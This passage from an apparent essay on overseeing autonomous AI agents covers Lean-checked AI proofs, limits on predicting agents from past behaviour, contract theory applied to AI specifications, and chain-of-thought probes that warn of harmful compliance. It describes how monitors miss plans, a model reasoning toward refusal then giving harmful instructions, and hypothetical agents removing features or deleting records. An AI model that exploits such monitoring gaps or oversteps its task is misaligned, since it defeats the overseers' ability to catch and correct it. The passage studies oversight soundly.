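This guarantee covers changes that nobody has thought of, including removing the feature. But it is only as good as the tests. If none of them uses the feature, the removal will go through.

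In mathematics, the test can be as strict as the goal. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, one of which proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as saying that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if one accepts a poor approximation. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a computer can easily find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. The problem becomes difficult when nearly all the constraints can hold together, but not all. The conjecture is that distinguishing these games from games where almost none of the constraints can hold together is at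 least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz describes a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and the short code that specialists knew. (A code here is a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors.) Moshkovitz still thinks another proof may exist, based on a more natural code. A specialist listing possible proofs in September would therefore probably have missed the one that uses the bizarre code.

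The day after the release, according to Aaronson, people appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. But this one came with a version in Lean, a language in which proofs are written as code and a program checks that every step follows. Mathematicians could therefore know that the conjecture was true before they understood why. OpenAI later withdrew three of the other papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

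The overseer's remaining task is to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But a different mistake in the statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a proof of the easy one.

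Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is only a corollary.

Even the statement of a theorem can be long. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families and 26 exceptions. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptions. Still, reading those lines is a task people know how to do, unlike foreseeing the proof.

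Most results are harder to check than a proof. The engineers can measure within minutes whether the website is faster, but they may not learn for months that the new code loses one order in ten thousand. A mathematician can also check a proof before relying on it, whereas the engineers find out whether customers miss the feature only after the agent has removed it.

When a task's result may take decades to appear, as with long-range forecasts or public policy, the overseer also lacks grounds for expecting a good one. The visitor in Yudkowsky's example would bet on reaching the airport because people who get into a friend's car usually arrive where they meant to go, but an agent that forecasts the year 2050 has no comparable record of success.

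### Ruling actions out

An overseer who can't predict what an agent will do may still be able to rule out some actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out when this is possible for someone who has only watched the agent in other settings. They assume that the agent picks the best decision according to its model of the world. The overseer can't see this model, but has seen how each decision turns out in one setting and assumes that the agent's beliefs about that setting are accurate. Many different models fit these observations.

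An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the overseer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every model that fits. The agent is strongly predictable if the overseer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the overseer can rule out the dangerous decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the setting where the overseer has watched it, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a particular level. Of every 100 earlier patients, 40 already had blood pressure at that level, and for those 40, B works every time and A half the time.

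Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at the new level. With the second drug, B might therefore work for anywhere from 40 to 100 patients, and A for anywhere from 20 to 80. Under one model that fits everything the overseer has seen, B works for 80 patients and A for 20. Under another, A works for 80 and B for 40. The overseer doesn't know which of these the AI believes, so it can't rule out either choice, even though it could predict the AI perfectly in the old setting.

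The result changes if the new setting is more like the old one. Suppose 90 of the 100 earlier patients already had the new blood pressure, and B works for 80 of those 90 and A for 30. With the second drug, B must then work for at least 80 patients and A for at most 40, so the overseer can rule out A. The AI is then strongly predictable if A and B are the only treatments, but only weakly predictable if there is a third that might work as well as B.

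Watching the agent in several settings narrows the ranges further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the overseer and the agent know only that something has changed, and not how, the overseer can't rule out any decision, no matter how long it has watched. The same is true if the agent's real goal has no known connection to the one the overseer measured.

A self-directed agent is likely to run into this problem often, because it partly chooses the situations it encounters. The website agent may open a configuration file that the engineers never included in a test, and its next decision depends on the file's contents. The ten-check program also encounters new situations, but it runs the same ten checks in each one.

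The engineers can rule out some actions without predicting the agent's plan. If the agent has no password for the customer database, it can't delete the records there, whatever plan it forms. Such a restriction is more dependable than an inference from past behaviour, but the engineers have to think of the danger first. The agent could still lose future orders by rewriting the code that saves them. The restriction also prevents the agent from repairing a fault inside the database.

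### Contracts that mention only consequences

Companies often sign contracts about products that nobody has designed yet. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't provide for every situation as fully as the parties would like, and one common explanation is that the parties can't foresee or describe all the situations. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that this inability shouldn't matter. People ultimately care about their payoffs, and if they can assign probabilities to those, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Under certain conditions, they do as well as if they could have described everything in advance.

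Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, shows how such a contract could work. Suppose a supplier is going to develop a component for a manufacturer, and neither can describe it yet. The supplier spends an amount r on research, which raises the component's value v to the manufacturer. The manufacturer spends an amount s on preparing a material, which lowers the supplier's production cost c. At delivery, the manufacturer announces v, the supplier announces c, and the contract sets the price with a constant k agreed at the start:

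price = v + c + k

If both are honest, the supplier ends up with v + k − r, so it gains the full value of its research and has a reason to do the right amount. The manufacturer ends up with −c − k − s. It bears the full cost of production, so it prepares the material properly. (The constant k is a negative number large enough for both to come out ahead.)

The manufacturer would pay less if it understated v. Suppose it announces 60 when the true value is 100. The supplier can challenge this, and the manufacturer must then pay a fine and either buy the component for 80 or take nothing. It would rather buy, which shows that it lied, because it would take nothing if the true value were 60. If the manufacturer takes nothing, the supplier pays twice the fine for a false accusation. Neither side therefore gains by lying, even though the contract never describes the component.

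An overseer could try something similar with an agent whose plans it can't list. The firm operating the website agent might owe the website's owner a fixed sum for every hour offline and every lost order, whatever plan caused them. Unlike the agent, the firm has money to lose, so it would have a reason to test the agent thoroughly and limit what the agent can do.

Economists have disputed the theorem on several grounds. The fine for a false accusation has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the manufacturer could profit by making a justified challenge fail. But just before paying an outsider, the two companies would both prefer to cancel that clause and split the money. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. In this model, and in a similar one by Segal, renegotiation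 and a vast number of possible situations together leave the parties no better off than they would be without a contract.

Maskin answers that these models depend on parties who don't mind risk. The contract could replace the fine for a false accusation with a coin toss, in which the supplier either pays the manufacturer a large sum or receives the same sum from it. On average the manufacturer gains nothing from the toss, so it has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. A supplier that dislikes risk would still avoid the toss.

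The theorem also requires that events that don't affect payoffs carry no information about how carefully someone worked. This condition often fails for AI agents. Suppose the website is equally fast after two runs, but the agent made a backup first in only one. Under a contract that covers only speed and lost orders, the two runs count the same, although the engineers would want to know about the difference before the next run.

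A more serious problem for overseers is that the parties have to forecast their payoffs, which Maskin concedes "may well be too much to expect". Tirole (1999) discusses the same tension in the wider literature, which assumes both that the parties are rational and that they find it hard to foresee or describe events. Maskin and Tirole don't propose their elaborate contracts for actual use. They take the theorem as a reason to develop a theory of limited rationality, which economists did not yet have.

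An overseer who doesn't know about a plan may also not know how much damage it could do. If the worst outcome is a day offline, the owner and the operator can agree on compensation without knowing how the outage might happen. But if the agent could do more damage than the operator could ever pay for, no fine gives the operator enough reason to be careful.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this literature to AI. A designer's specification for an agent is something like an incomplete contract, because it can't cover every situation. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. A technician hired to speed up a website knows not to delete the payment page, even if the contract mentions only speed. On this view, an agent needs to be able to fill gaps the same way. This would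 help with plans nobody foresaw, since the agent would apply the unwritten terms to any plan it came up with. But the overseer would have to find out whether the agent fills gaps as a person would, and past behaviour may not be enough to show that.

### Reading the reasoning as it happens

A reasoning model also gives overseers a chain of thought in ordinary language, which many fixed procedures don't provide. A game program that searches to a set depth, for example, leaves behind only scored positions and no explanation of its choice. If the website agent writes "the slow page depends on this feature, so I could remove it", an engineer who is reading along learns of the plan in time to stop it, even though no one could have foreseen it that morning.

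This works only if the chain contains what the agent is going to do. He and colleagues' locality theorem shows that when a task needs long step-by-step work, that work must appear in the chain. A choice that takes little computation need not appear there.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested one such choice, whether a model complies with a harmful request or refuses it. They used open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Further training on mathematics and science had made these models less likely to refuse, so they often complied. In one chain, a model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

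The researchers compared several ways of predicting the response from the chain. People, language models and trained classifiers used the text, while a linear probe used the model's activations. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that were actual refusals) and recall (the share of actual refusals that the method predicted).

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

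If there are ten refusals and a method predicts ten, seven of them correctly, it scores 70. In the main test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, guessing scored 27, the best text-based method about 52, and the probe 69. The gap was smaller on another set of requests, where the best text-based method scored 65 and the probe 74.

Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe in a smaller test. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the chain. The chains were in coherent English, but they often didn't indicate what the model would do.

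Chan and colleagues then tested how early the probe could give a warning. They gave it only the first part of each chain and had it predict the response that would follow the whole chain. Its F1 was about 50 with none of the chain and rose roughly linearly to between 75 and 80 with the complete chain. The probe needed about half of the chain to predict the response reasonably reliably. An overseer who intervenes early therefore has to accept more false alarms and misses, and the probe makes many mistakes even with the whole chain.

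The rise from 50 to nearly 80 comes from activations, so it doesn't measure how much the written text reveals. The probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. It can separate refusing from complying because the researchers had labelled hundreds of cases of each. A probe trained to detect deleted records would give no warning that the agent was about to remove a feature. Someone reading the text could notice a plan that nobody had anticipated, if the agent had written it down.

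These were small models from 2025, and the study covered only refusals, so the numbers may not carry over to current models or longer tasks. Refusals are also a hard case for anyone reading chains, because a model can decide to refuse without much reasoning. Tracing a fault through several files takes many steps that build on each other, and a chain has to record more of them. But Esakkiraja and colleagues found invented justifications in their tool experiment, which is a reason for caution here too. An overseer who finds no alarming sentence in a chain can't conclude that the plan is harmless.

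Length is also a practical obstacle. One student estimated that studying all the training examples properly would have taken 20 hours. An agent that runs for a day writes far more than an engineer could read in time, so another program has to do most of the reading. The text classifiers became slightly less accurate as chains grew longer.

### Going back to fixed procedures

If none of this is good enough, an overseer can take away some of the agent's freedom to choose its own reasoning. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, makes a related case for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and supervise directly, instead of training a whole system on its final results. This is most attractive when nobody can yet check the results, as with a forecast for 2050. An expert can still check today whether each step of the forecast used sound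 data and a valid inference.

Ought's proposal doesn't strictly require a fixed procedure, because people could also supervise steps an agent chose for itself. But that would be slower, since they would have to judge each new kind of step as it came up. With a fixed procedure, they can examine every kind of step once, before the first run.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that such restrictions put an AI at a serious disadvantage. In the essay, a tool AI only supplies information and people decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern expected agents to be better at both acting and thinking, because a system that learns to choose good actions can use the same methods to learn which data to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. Companies that kept to tools would then lose business to those that used agents.

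The size of the loss depends on the task. The comparison by Jung and colleagues suggests that a company gives up almost nothing by using a fixed workflow to write functions, and its engineers can inspect the procedure in advance. For search questions that each need different steps, a fixed workflow would give up most of the correct answers.

A fixed outer procedure also doesn't make every plan foreseeable. If one of its steps is "have a reasoning model propose a repair", the engineers know when the proposal will come but not what it will be. They could still require a backup first, then a written proposal, then an engineer's approval before anything changes on the live website. The agent could investigate however it liked, and the engineers would see a proposal to remove the feature before it affected any customers. However, someone would have to read every proposal, and could reject only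 those whose faults were visible in the text.
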